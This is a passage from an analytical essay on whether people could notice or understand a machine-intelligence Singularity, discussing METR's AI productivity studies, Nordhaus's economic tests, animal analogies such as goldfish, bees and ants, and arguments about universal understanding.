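| 100 | 10 years | 34 years |
| 30 | 3 years | 27 years |

The old points would have fitted Franklin's line almost perfectly, but the recent ones would have been far off it. He could have worked out from the size of the error that T was still more than two centuries away. But the recent part of such a chart also depends most on which events the compiler counts as major. People know far more about the last hundred years than about a typical century of the Stone Age. If they list recent inventions one by one and lump the older ones together, they will get a fairly straight line whenever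 they draw the chart. So Kelly has a good case against this chart, but not against every attempt to find a T.

It is better to use measurements that don't depend on someone choosing events from history. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to each of four measures of AI capability. It then compared how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it, so that a flexible curve could not win merely by fitting noise. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Kelly's argument would suggest that this kind of test is impossible. However, evidence of acceleration falls far short of evidence for a particular T.

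### Neurons, first speakers and sleepers

Kelly gives more weight to the argument that people inside such a transition cannot perceive it. He writes that the growth from a few neurons to an alert mind would seem slow and smooth to a neuron, and that only the finished mind could look back and see a break. He also retells a friend's story in which someone at a campfire 100,000 years ago announces that they are all talking, in words. Kelly says this could never have happened. The investor Esther Dyson gave him another example, waking up, which people understand afterwards but do not foresee in their dreams.

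People with instruments are in a much better position than any of these. A neuron has no dated records and can't compare this year's brain with last year's. Language probably took many generations to develop, and without writing nobody could check how their great-grandparents had talked. People today can give a ten-year-old program and a new one the same test. A sleeper's dream is more like Hutter's sealed world, where nothing from outside gets in, but even then some dreamers realise that they are dreaming.

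Kelly's essay also opens by remarking that people seem to be going through a singularity-like event with computers and the web. He could hardly have noticed this in 2006 if people could not perceive such events from within.

In a more careful version of the claim, he says that people notice things speeding up, but the speed hides the real change, "a change in the rules of the game". This may well be right about consequences. Someone in 1500 could have counted printed books without foreseeing the Reformation. But a Singularity here means a growth in machine intelligence, which people could measure long before they understood how it would affect them.

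Hindsight can also make gradual change look sudden. In his 2026 essay *Peri-Singular*, the writer Mark Pesce points out that the extinction at the end of the Permian, which wiped out 85% of species, looks almost instantaneous in the rocks but took tens of thousands of years or more. He attributes the apparent suddenness to the sampling rate. Participants who see gradual change may therefore have better data than later observers who see a sudden jump.

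### Has it already happened?

If a Singularity could pass unrecognised, one might already have happened. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that one had, an idea he called a "semi-crank pet notion". He identified it as the industrial revolution, which he said was over by the close of 1918. He pointed to exponential and unpredictable growth in technology, a profound change in human life, and the removal of old limits of space and time. He also cited markets and modern bureaucracies, vast inhuman systems for processing information that operated without regard even for the people inside them.

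In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan argued that companies already make things no single mind can grasp, such as a Boeing 747, so as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the Singularity had happened or was under way.

Neither case meets the definition used here, since Shalizi himself says that markets and bureaucracies "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". The industrial revolution is still evidence against Kelly's claim. People in the nineteenth century often wrote about how railways and telegraphs were shrinking the world. They noticed the change, even though they had no settled account of what it meant.

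Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks the Singularity is under way. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and that so far it was much less weird than one might expect. He expects living through it to feel "impressive but manageable", because people soon take each wonder for granted. He adds that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", which is also Kelly's point about exponentials.

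An event horizon is an odd metaphor for something a person claims to have noticed, because a traveller can only work out where it was by using a theory of the black hole. Altman gives no comparable calculation. His essay is better evidence that surprise is a poor measure of progress, since people stop being surprised by what the machines can do even though the machines can still do it.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, takes the horizon to mean a system that can improve itself without people, and doubts that anyone has built one. He grants that some systems improve parts of their own machinery, but under human direction. Altman concedes much of this when he calls the current use of AI in AI research only a "larval version" of self-improvement. But research can speed up long before machines can do it alone, and people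 can try to measure that speedup.

### Looking for a Singularity in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked in American economic statistics for signs of an economic Singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20% a year. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, but he saw no reason why this alone should make the whole economy accelerate. Consumers can't eat electronic output, and most production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information.

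The outcome in his model depends on how easily information can replace those other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, firms that get cheaper computing shift their spending towards it, and the fast-improving input accounts for a growing share of production. If it is below one, spending shifts towards the inputs that have not become cheaper, and these hold growth back. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation from an earlier version of the paper in which technology improves capital by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth in the simulation speeds up even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

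Nordhaus applied six tests on the production side.

| Sign of an approaching Singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity growth | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Positive, but about a century away |
| Accelerating rise of capital relative to output | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive, but more than a century away |
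| Hidden productivity growth outside information technology | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near, and that its approach would "flash warning signals". His tests are a good example of what participants can do with ordinary records. Their dating is weak because he extended slow trends at their past rates. The early part of a hyperbola is also slow, so this method would tend to give a late date even if acceleration were coming. His data also end before the AI systems that now do research existed.

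The economy may be the wrong place to look first for signs of a Singularity. Hal Finney suggested in 1998 that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, which would make economic growth a poor measure of progress. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could use. Both could be right, in which case a large increase in machine intelligence would show up late in the national accounts.

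### When feeling faster and being faster come apart

In his essay, Altman mentions scientists who say that AI has made them two or three times as productive. A study by METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has shown that such impressions can be far from the truth. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task took about two hours. Programmers described each task and forecast how long it would take before a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on it.

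Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had saved them 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists a cut of 38%.

The programmers reported their own times for each task, with screen recordings as further evidence, so the people who had the mistaken impression also supplied most of the data that corrected it. A programmer can do a task for the first time only once, with AI or without it, and has to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Random assignment replaces that imagined outcome with an average over many comparable tasks.

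The trial was small and tested early-2025 tools on large, mature projects that the programmers knew unusually well. Becker and colleagues warn that it provides little evidence about other settings or later models. Its result about self-perception probably generalises better than the slowdown.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the measurement with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now cut task times by 18% among programmers from the original trial and by 4% among new recruits, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without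 it. Others worked on something else while their AI agents were busy, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

As in Hutter's sealed world, the participants were losing their unaccelerated comparison, in this case because people didn't want to be part of it. METR's remedies include higher pay, shorter and more intensive trials, and fixed tasks. The comparison is still possible, but it gets more expensive as the tools improve.

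Saving time is also different from producing more value. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of some data may save many hours compared with building it by hand, but might never have built it without AI. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much more value they created with AI, as well as considering speed.

### Measuring AI research from inside a company

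The most direct attempt to measure a feedback loop of the kind Good described took place at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there from August to October 2026, with access to internal test scores and interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the main results. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

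Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

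Anthropic's staff had a very different impression of the size of the effect. Users of the best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, and in an earlier review (METR, 2026) had criticised a similar Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Even accurate estimates would only describe individual productivity, and a company doesn't move 12 times as fast when its programmers do, because experiments still take time and computers.

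Output figures can also overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that individual researchers became more than twice as productive, well short of eight times.

So the insiders noticed the acceleration but were poor judges of its size. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that Anthropic said in August that its models were not yet producing two years of progress in one. METR's estimate for October was about that rate. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to state exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

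The estimate itself is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they would like.

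A doubled rate of progress also doesn't establish hyperbolic growth, because growth is exponential again, with a shorter doubling time, if progress settles at the new rate. Evidence for a hyperbola would be a series of further increases in the rate, each arriving sooner than the last.

Totals can also mislead, because the sum of two steady exponentials can look like acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the revenue increased.

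People outside the companies can follow Epoch AI's index, but it mostly covers public models. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The case for a sustained acceleration at Anthropic became much stronger once METR included unreleased models.

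## Argument by analogy: goldfish, insects, ants and bacteria

People can follow statistics like METR's without understanding anything the machines think. Many writers doubt that people could ever understand a mind far above their own, and they usually argue by analogy with animals. They say a superintelligence would be to people what people are to some simpler creature, and since that creature can't understand people, people couldn't understand the superintelligence.

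The animal in the analogy varies. The astronomer Martin Rees, in Edge's *WHAT DO YOU THINK ABOUT MACHINES THAT THINK?* (2015), thought that machines might have insights as far beyond human imagination as string theory is beyond a mouse. The investor Brad Feld, in *ants and the superintelligence* (2016), described humans from an ant's point of view, as huge outside forces that the ant can neither picture nor communicate with. RTHK's *Prodigal Son bowled over by advanced AI catch* (2025) reports that Masayoshi Son, the chief executive of SoftBank, told South Korea's president that a human brain differs from a goldfish's by a factor of 10,000, that AI will be 10,000 times smarter than people, and that therefore "we will become fish".

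The argument needs two premises, which people who use it seldom state. The first is that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. On Son's scale, if a goldfish scores 1, a person scores 10,000 and the AI scores 100 million. Without such a scale, nobody can say that a superintelligence would be as far above people as people are above goldfish. The second premise is that a gap of this size prevents the lower mind from understanding the higher one, wherever on the scale the gap falls. If that is false, people might understand a good deal about a superintelligence even if the gap were that large.

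Nobody has observed a similar gap between humans and a more intelligent mind. Every example compares humans with a less intelligent organism that has no language, so adding more examples provides little evidence about what happens above the human level.

Son also said that advanced AI could win the Nobel Prize in Literature. That fits badly with the goldfish analogy, because a novelist who wins the prize has communicated with human readers unusually well.

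### Vinge's goldfish

The best source on the analogy is still the 1998 exchange Hanson organised, because Vinge had to defend the analogy there against people who took superintelligence as seriously as he did.

Vinge liked to compare explaining the modern world to Mark Twain with explaining it to a goldfish. If a time machine brought Twain to the twenty-first century, he would lack only information. People could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and he would probably enjoy himself. Nobody could explain it to a goldfish, because it lacks the kind of mind that could use the information. Vinge claimed that earlier inventions left people in Twain's position, but that superhuman intelligence would put them in the goldfish's. Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reproduces a 2008 interview in which Vinge used the example again, remarking that a goldfish could not understand the interview.

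The choice of animal greatly affects what the analogy implies. In the debate with Finney and colleagues, Vinge compared the coming change to the step from a chimpanzee to a human, and added "or a goldfish" with a smiley. Captive chimpanzees have learned to use signs to ask people for things and can often tell what a person is trying to do. If people were to a superintelligence as chimpanzees are to people, they could communicate with it about some things, but not about most of what it cared about.

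Vinge's comparison with an embryo, in the same message, is mainly about whether someone who changed that much would still be the same person. It is less relevant to understanding, because a four-cell embryo has no mind with which to try to understand anything. The comparison matters more for insiders, because after a change that large, someone may remember the Singularity from within, but it is doubtful whether that would be the person who went in.

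Hanson had argued that the goldfish analogy fails because people, unlike goldfish, have general language and abstract thought. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition, and that he had come to find a more level-headed view of superhumans increasingly plausible. Hanson then wrote on the mailing list that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally. But Vinge still held the intuition in the 2008 interview, where he said he leaned more strongly than most people towards the view that we can't see beyond the Singularity.

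To picture a superhuman under the level-headed view, Vinge borrowed the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's idea that a mind is a society of simpler agents. A superhuman's internal society might be far more complicated than a person's, but the top agent, which makes the decisions, might not be much deeper than a human. From the outside, such a superhuman would seem a lot like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

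If Vinge was right about this, people might find the top agent fairly easy to talk to. But it might not be able to explain its best ideas, because they would come ready-made from processes it has limited access to, much as a chess master may feel that a move is wrong before finding the reason. Part of the difficulty would then lie in the superintelligence itself, and a more intelligent listener would not remove it. The goldfish analogy leaves this out because it attributes the whole difficulty to the listener.

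### Is there a ladder of intelligence?

Kelly (2017) rejects the scale premise in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He compares it to the old belief in a ladder of being, with lower animals on the rungs below humans. Evolution produced no such ladder. Every living species comes from more than three billion years of unbroken reproduction, so bacteria and cockroaches are as highly evolved as people.

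Kelly thinks intelligence consists of many kinds of cognition, each with its own range. If it were a single quantity, zoologists should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence, but nobody has a measure that does so. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do.

This is a strong objection to Son's numbers, because it isn't clear what the 10,000 counts. It can hardly be neurons alone, since an African elephant has about three times as many as a person. One can average many abilities into a single score, as Hutter and Legg did, but the size of a gap then depends on the formula, as in Hutter's chess example. So "as far above us as we are above goldfish" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the scale and explains why distances on it should predict understanding.

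The analogy requires only that some minds can form ideas that others can't, even if minds can't all be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. People can clearly form ideas that squirrels can't, such as those in tax law, even though squirrels are good at remembering where they buried acorns. A superintelligence might likewise be worse than people at several things and still have ideas that no human could follow.

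Kelly also argued that a general-purpose mind can't do everything as well as specialised ones, because every design involves trade-offs. That was easier to believe in 2017, before general-purpose models began to overtake specialised programs at many tasks. He has a better point when he asks why people assume that the limit of intelligence is as far above them as they are above an ant. Hutter considered the possibility that it isn't and thought this unlikely, but neither of them had direct evidence.

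Communication might not be any easier if minds don't rank on a single scale of intelligence. Kelly expects AI to produce many kinds of minds that are "extra-human" rather than superhuman, and his list of possible minds includes one that uses quantum computing and has a logic people can't understand.

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, draws a reason for pessimism from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, people could not understand it (Shanahan, 2012). He takes this to mean that understanding depends on a shared form of life, which includes an organism's biology, values and culture. A lion is no more intelligent than a person, so the obstacle is its different form of life. Shanahan then asks how much more inscrutable the successor of a human-level AI would be.

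This argument is probably weaker when applied to AI that has learned from human writing, because such AI shares far more of human culture than a lion does, though none of the biology. People also know a great deal about what lions want, when they hunt and how they treat rivals, and much of what a talking lion said would presumably be about these subjects.

### What insects can predict

Hal Finney disputed the repetition premise. He argued that insects probably understand nothing and may be more like robots programmed by evolution. They don't understand flowers or other insects either, so their failure to understand people isn't evidence of a particular gap between insects and people. Similarly, a goldfish can't explain the behaviour of other goldfish.

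Finney tried to repair the analogy by replacing understanding, which insects lack, with the rough model of the world contained in their instincts. A butterfly's instincts lead it to find flowers, avoid predators and rest when it needs to. Finney thought that this model, judged in its own terms, works as well for humans as for everything else. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to get away from, which is reasonable because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived off people for a very long time without anticipating anything else about them. By analogy, Finney expected people to draw some simple and correct conclusions about what far greater minds would do, even if people could not imagine those minds' inner lives.

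This is a better analogy than the original, but it may be too comforting. Insects evolved to cope with large animals over many generations and countless deaths, and people would have no such period of adjustment. Insects also cope badly with anything new. Household ant bait is a slow poison mixed with food, which workers carry home and share with the colony. The ants' model correctly classifies the bait as food but has no category for food that kills days later. So Finney's simple predictions would be least reliable where a superintelligence had a reason to exploit them.

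In his comment for Hanson, Bostrom wrote that people may be unable to imagine what a higher being's life is like and still be able to predict much of what it does. He imagined a future in which posthumans arrange the universe to contain as much pleasure as possible. People today could predict that outcome without knowing what the pleasure would feel like. In that one sense, Bostrom wrote, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish.

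People are already in this position with bees. No human knows what ultraviolet light looks like to a bee, but people discovered by experiment that bees see it, and cameras can record the ultraviolet markings that guide bees to nectar.

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere that grows at a large fraction of the speed of light. If there were many independent competing agents, he expected economics to explain some of their behaviour. If a superintelligence kept the values its makers had given it, he thought people could use those values to predict roughly where it would end up, because it would have the technology to make the world conform to them. He granted that it might be hard to work out what physical arrangement would best satisfy a given value. Predicting from the makers' values also assumes that they manage to instil the values they intended, which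 is still an unsolved problem.

Michael Nielsen, then a quantum physicist, added that people can rule some things out. Special relativity gives strong reasons to think that nobody can signal faster than light. In 1982, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. If current physics is right, these limits bind any mind, however intelligent. A goldfish couldn't identify any such limit on people. Vinge had suggested that after the Singularity any goal would be attainable if people could state it and objectively measure success, but he accepted that Nielsen had found exceptions.

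The word "unknowable" also harmed the discussion. Anders Sandberg complained that many conversations ended with someone announcing that nobody could predict anything about the world after the Singularity, which stopped inquiry as "It is the Will of God" does among believers. In July 1998, for example, a contributor to the mailing list saw no way for anyone "who goes on two legs" to speculate sensibly about a superintelligence. Another contributor, Dan Clemmensen, gave Hanson a more useful answer, because people could respond to it by looking for evidence or trying different assumptions. He objected that the assumptions in Hanson's paper about a superintelligence's structure and motives were reasonable but unsupported.

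Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying to look further ahead. Vinge replied that he enjoyed such speculation himself, and that it would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition was slow. Bostrom argued that if people could know nothing about the consequences of their actions beyond the Singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well.

### Bacteria

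In the 1998 exchange, the contributors used bacteria for quite different purposes, but none used them to show that a superintelligence couldn't talk to people.

Nielsen argued that superintelligent machines need not dominate people. Both humans and bacteria have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what one measures. They can coexist because they mostly need different things. If the machines preferred a niche that people barely use, large parts of human life might go on much as before. People might even make use of some of what the machines did, as people and the *Penicillium* fungus have made use of each other. This argument is about competition for resources. Bacteria thrive in the human gut without either side explaining anything to the other, so coexistence is not evidence for or against the possibility of communication.

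Vinge, who found the comparison especially interesting, agreed that humans and superhumans might share the same area, and suggested that people might mistake a superintelligence for a force of nature. He added that the best places for a superintelligence might be elsewhere, such as the surface of a neutron star, where higher data rates are possible, although "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck in the human domain. His remark about a force of nature bears on communication, because people wouldn't try to talk to something they took for one. But it describes a superintelligence that people fail to notice, and one that wanted their attention could presumably get it, whereas a person can't get the attention of bacteria, which have no concept of another mind.

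Vinge used bacteria as a model for the higher minds in an essay he had written for a 1996 science fiction convention and appended to his replies. Bacteria pass genes to one another across a very wide range of types, so even the losers of a competition can contribute to later solutions. Vinge compared the whole kingdom to a library of some four billion years of solutions, including many long out of use. He then imagined a worldwide network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, exchanging parts of themselves just as freely. Large minds would form to work on a hard problem and break up into smaller ones afterwards, as companies do. Losers would not die, and the boundaries between selves would keep moving.

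Vinge wrote that this future was in a sense "beyond human knowing", then described it in some detail. He used bacteria to make post-human minds slightly easier to imagine, which is roughly the opposite of what he did with the goldfish.

Bacteria would be a poor choice for the argument from incomprehension, even though they make the gap in intelligence look as wide as possible. A bacterium has no nervous system, so it fails to understand people for the same reason a pebble does. Its failure tells us very little about how one mind fails to understand another.

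### What people have managed to tell bees

People send messages to much simpler creatures, and honeybees are the best example. A forager that has found food performs a waggle dance on the comb when she gets home. If she waggles straight up, the food is in the direction of the sun. If she waggles 40 degrees to the right of vertical, the food is 40 degrees to the right of the sun. A longer waggle run means the food is farther away.

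In the late 1980s, a team led by the Danish biologist Axel Michelsen built a brass bee, coated it in beeswax and had a computer steer it through the waggle dance inside a hive. The model also handed out drops of sugar water, as a real dancer does. It recruited fewer bees than a live dancer would, but the bees that followed its dance flew out and searched in roughly the direction and at roughly the distance the researchers had chosen.

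Researchers can use a dancing machine to tell a bee something true, specific and new to her, although the gap in intelligence is at least as wide as most of those in the analogy. She can check it by flying to the place indicated. But she learns only what another bee could have told her. The dance conveys a direction, a distance and some indication of how good the food is, and a cleverer sender can't add anything else. The researchers can't use it to tell her that a machine is performing it, that they want to test a theory, or that they will remove the food at noon.

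Karl von Frisch, who decoded the dance, found by experiment that it has no way to express "up". He and his colleagues placed a hive at the foot of a radio tower and took some foragers to food at the top. The foragers came home and danced, but their nestmates searched the fields around the tower and not the air above it.

Unlike bees with their dance, people can use old words to define new ones. That is how they talk about ultraviolet light, viruses and imaginary numbers, which once had no names. People may still lack something as basic as the "up" missing from the bees' dance. If so, they might not notice, since a bee doesn't experience her dance as incomplete.

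### What ants could ask of people

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, considers what the lower creature could usefully request, whereas most versions of the analogy are about what it could understand. He imagines that ants have somehow gained the power to make humans serve their interests, which means doing what the ants would want by their own concepts, not what humans would consider good for ants. He tells the story as seven short memoirs by humans who live under different versions of the arrangement.

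| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks the ants know, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | Disease kills the colonies, and the humans have never studied disease |
| Whatever brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony | They farm anteaters in order to have more to kill |
| The known tasks, with free time for study | They identify the deadly fungus but do nothing about it |
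| Study freely and inform the ants, without acting themselves | The ants learn where food and predators are, but nobody can explain disease to them |
| Act on their own theories, but only in ways the ants recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They spread through the galaxy to protect ants that don't know what a planet is |
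| What the ants would want if they understood everything | A council of humans has to guess, and sends some ants travelling at close to the speed of light |

The fourth memoir bears most directly on whether a higher mind could describe what it sees. Its humans are like an AI that may only answer questions, which some researchers have proposed as a safe design. They want to help, they know about the fungus, and they have learned to signal the locations of food and predators, which is about as much as Michelsen's team could do with bees. Even a true message doesn't always help, because some ants can't escape a predator even when they know where it is. The fungus kills the colonies because no signal the ants can receive is about infection.

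The seventh memoir is the most pessimistic about whether ants could tell the council what they want. The council has given up on asking them and tries to infer their wishes from the little they can communicate. Conitzer doubts that there is always a fact about what the ants would want. To have an opinion on travel near the speed of light, ants would have to be so different that they would hardly be the same creatures. If the council decided to give ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, it would be acting mainly on its own view of what is good.

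Conitzer acknowledges that the analogy is limited, since ants could never create such a situation, and ants and people both evolved, while people would have built the AI. He also assumes that nobody improves human brains. More importantly for this question, he stipulates that the ants can't understand. In the memoirs, he works out what follows if people are in the same position, but he gives no evidence that they are.

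Conitzer also considers the possibility that people, though clearly less intelligent than a superintelligence, could with a lot of effort still take a useful part in decisions. The superintelligence might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one of them after a lifetime of study, perhaps with AI to help. Or people might need a few generations of work to catch up with it. Conitzer finds it hard to be confident of this, because it requires that nothing important lies permanently beyond human understanding. As some evidence against it, he mentions quantum physics, which people still find hard to grasp intuitively a century after its development.

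Quantum physics seems a weak example. Physicists have no agreed intuitive picture of it, but they pass the test of understanding because they regularly apply the theory to new problems, such as designing lasers and computer chips. At most, it shows that people can understand a theory without an intuitive picture of it.

The ants are also worse off than people because they can't ask whether there is a danger for which they have no signal, a limitation Conitzer's memoirs don't explore. People can ask this, and they can ask for the answer as an explanation, as plain advice, or as something they can test. A time traveller to Europe in 1348 could have told people to keep away from rats and fleas, and could have explained that living things too small to see were causing the plague. People would have needed some convincing, but their languages already had words for "living", "small" and "see".

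## Philosophical argument: is there anything humans could not be made to understand?

Some writers think people can understand anything because they can define new words with old ones. According to this view, called universality, any mind with general language and reasoning can understand whatever can be understood, given time and memory. If this is true, a superintelligence could in principle describe everything it sees to people, and only practical obstacles would remain. The opposing view, called cognitive closure, is that a kind of mind may be unable to form certain concepts however long it tries.

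### The case for universality

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Hanson based his objection to the goldfish analogy on the distinction between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and restricted ones, which can't. Theories of language, logic and computation all draw this distinction sharply. Hanson thinks humans became general when they acquired language, perhaps because life in large tribes required tracking who thought what about whom. Other animals have impressive skills but can barely abstract from them. He concluded that a gap like the one between goldfish and people can't exist between people and smarter minds, because people are already general. He allowed that the best future minds might need concepts nobody had developed yet, but he saw little reason to think those concepts would be impossible to explain.

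Damien Sullivan had made a similar argument two years earlier in *PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky*, a message to the same mailing list. He proposed that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings "share the same area of comprehensibility". A higher mind might think faster or hold ideas too big for a human memory, but he compared this to the difference between an old computer and a newer one with more memory. A difference in kind would be like the one between a wristwatch and a computer, and he thought that believing in such a difference between humans and higher minds was purely a matter of faith.

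In July 1998, Sullivan summed up the argument as "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." People who expect AI to reach the human level usually assume that thinking is a kind of computation, and that one general-purpose computer can do whatever another can. Sullivan found it slightly incoherent to use these assumptions to argue that AI is possible, and then claim that the AI would have thoughts people are intrinsically unable to follow.

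The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, made the best-known case for universality in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks people differ from other animals because they create explanations. In an interview with KERA (2011), a broadcaster in Texas, he gave the example of cities, which people build instead of adapting to the landscape as species that can't generate knowledge do. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay on the blog Fallible Pieces, quotes his conclusion that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". An alien or an AI that creates explanations would also count as a person. It might be faster or remember more, but Deutsch thinks people could make up the difference with computers. He regards the idea that only superhumans could understand some things as little better than an appeal to the supernatural.

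That last charge seems unfair. The fungus that kills the colonies in Conitzer's story is an ordinary part of nature, even though no ant could understand it. Similarly, a limit on what people can understand would not make anything in nature magical. Deutsch could reply that ants don't explain anything, so they don't show what explainers can do. But this assumes that explaining is an all-or-nothing ability, which his critics dispute.

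Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* criticizes Deutsch's hope that science will keep making the world more comprehensible. Whether science will do so is a different question from whether humans could understand everything, because science could stall for lack of money or experiments even if they could.

### What a universal Turing machine can do

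Sullivan's argument depends on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing imagined a machine that works on a paper tape divided into squares. It reads one symbol at a time and follows a fixed table of rules to write a symbol, move one square along the tape, or go to a different part of the table. Different tables make the machine do different tasks, such as adding numbers or sorting names. Turing showed that one table can make the machine imitate any other such machine. If the tape begins with a description of the other machine's table, this universal machine looks up what the other machine would do at each step and does it.

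This is why the same phone can run a calculator and a chess program. Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, so a person can also carry out the universal machine's steps. Each step requires only reading a symbol, consulting the table and writing something down.

A person with unlimited paper and time could therefore work out anything a digital computer can. This is true even if the computer runs a superintelligence, and Vinge did not rely on an exception. In his response to Sullivan, he wrote that he had no expectation that superhumans could discover first causes or compute effectively with infinite numbers, although such things no longer seemed "starkly impossible" to him.

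Turing's result sets no limit on how long the person would take. If an AI model performs a trillion arithmetic operations per word, a person doing one operation every ten seconds without rest would need about 317,000 years to produce the model's next word. Sullivan granted that people might run out of memory, and that a detailed understanding of a greater mind might be obsolete by the time they reached it. He compared this to an old processor trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day.

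### Following the rules without understanding them

A more serious problem for Sullivan is that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. Universal computers can be extremely simple. Rule 110, for example, is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so the whole rule covers just eight cases. The mathematician Matthew Cook proved that, with the right starting pattern, Rule 110 can carry out any computation. It could simulate quantum physics, but hardly anyone would say that this would make it understand quantum physics. So people's ability to act as universal Turing machines does not show that they can understand everything.

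The philosopher John Searle made a related point in 1980 with a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and uses a rulebook to answer incoming Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. To people outside, the replies look like those of a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many philosophers answer that the whole system, made up of the person, the rulebook and the paper, does understand Chinese. Both sides accept that the person still doesn't know what the characters mean. Someone who ran a superintelligence's program by hand would be in the same position, so neither view supports the argument from universality.

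Hanson also switches between the two in his comment. He wrote that some "really stupid" computer programs can understand almost anything if people explain it in enough detail, and that smarter ones such as Cyc, a long-running project to write common sense into a computer by hand, need less detail. A program can store any statement that someone types in, but to understand it, the program must be able to use the idea on new problems. The programs of 1998 could do little of that outside narrow fields.

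In his 1996 reply to Sullivan, Yudkowsky gave an example that falls somewhere between blind rule-following and ordinary understanding. He imagined a man with no visual cortex, who can't picture anything or remember what seeing was like, and asked whether this man could comprehend one of M. C. Escher's drawings of impossible staircases and buildings. He answered yes, "but only intellectually", as a problem about whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. The man would pass the test of understanding if he could work out from a description that a new building was impossible, though this would take him far longer than it takes a sighted person to glance at the picture.

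Yudkowsky thought that even someone with unlimited memory might need billions of lifetimes to reach a "distant causal comprehension" of one of a higher mind's offhand inventions, much as a person might trace the workings of the visual cortex neuron by neuron. He said it was too early to discuss anything totally incomprehensible. He and Sullivan disagreed less on this point than they seemed to, since Sullivan had claimed only that people could understand everything "given time and data".

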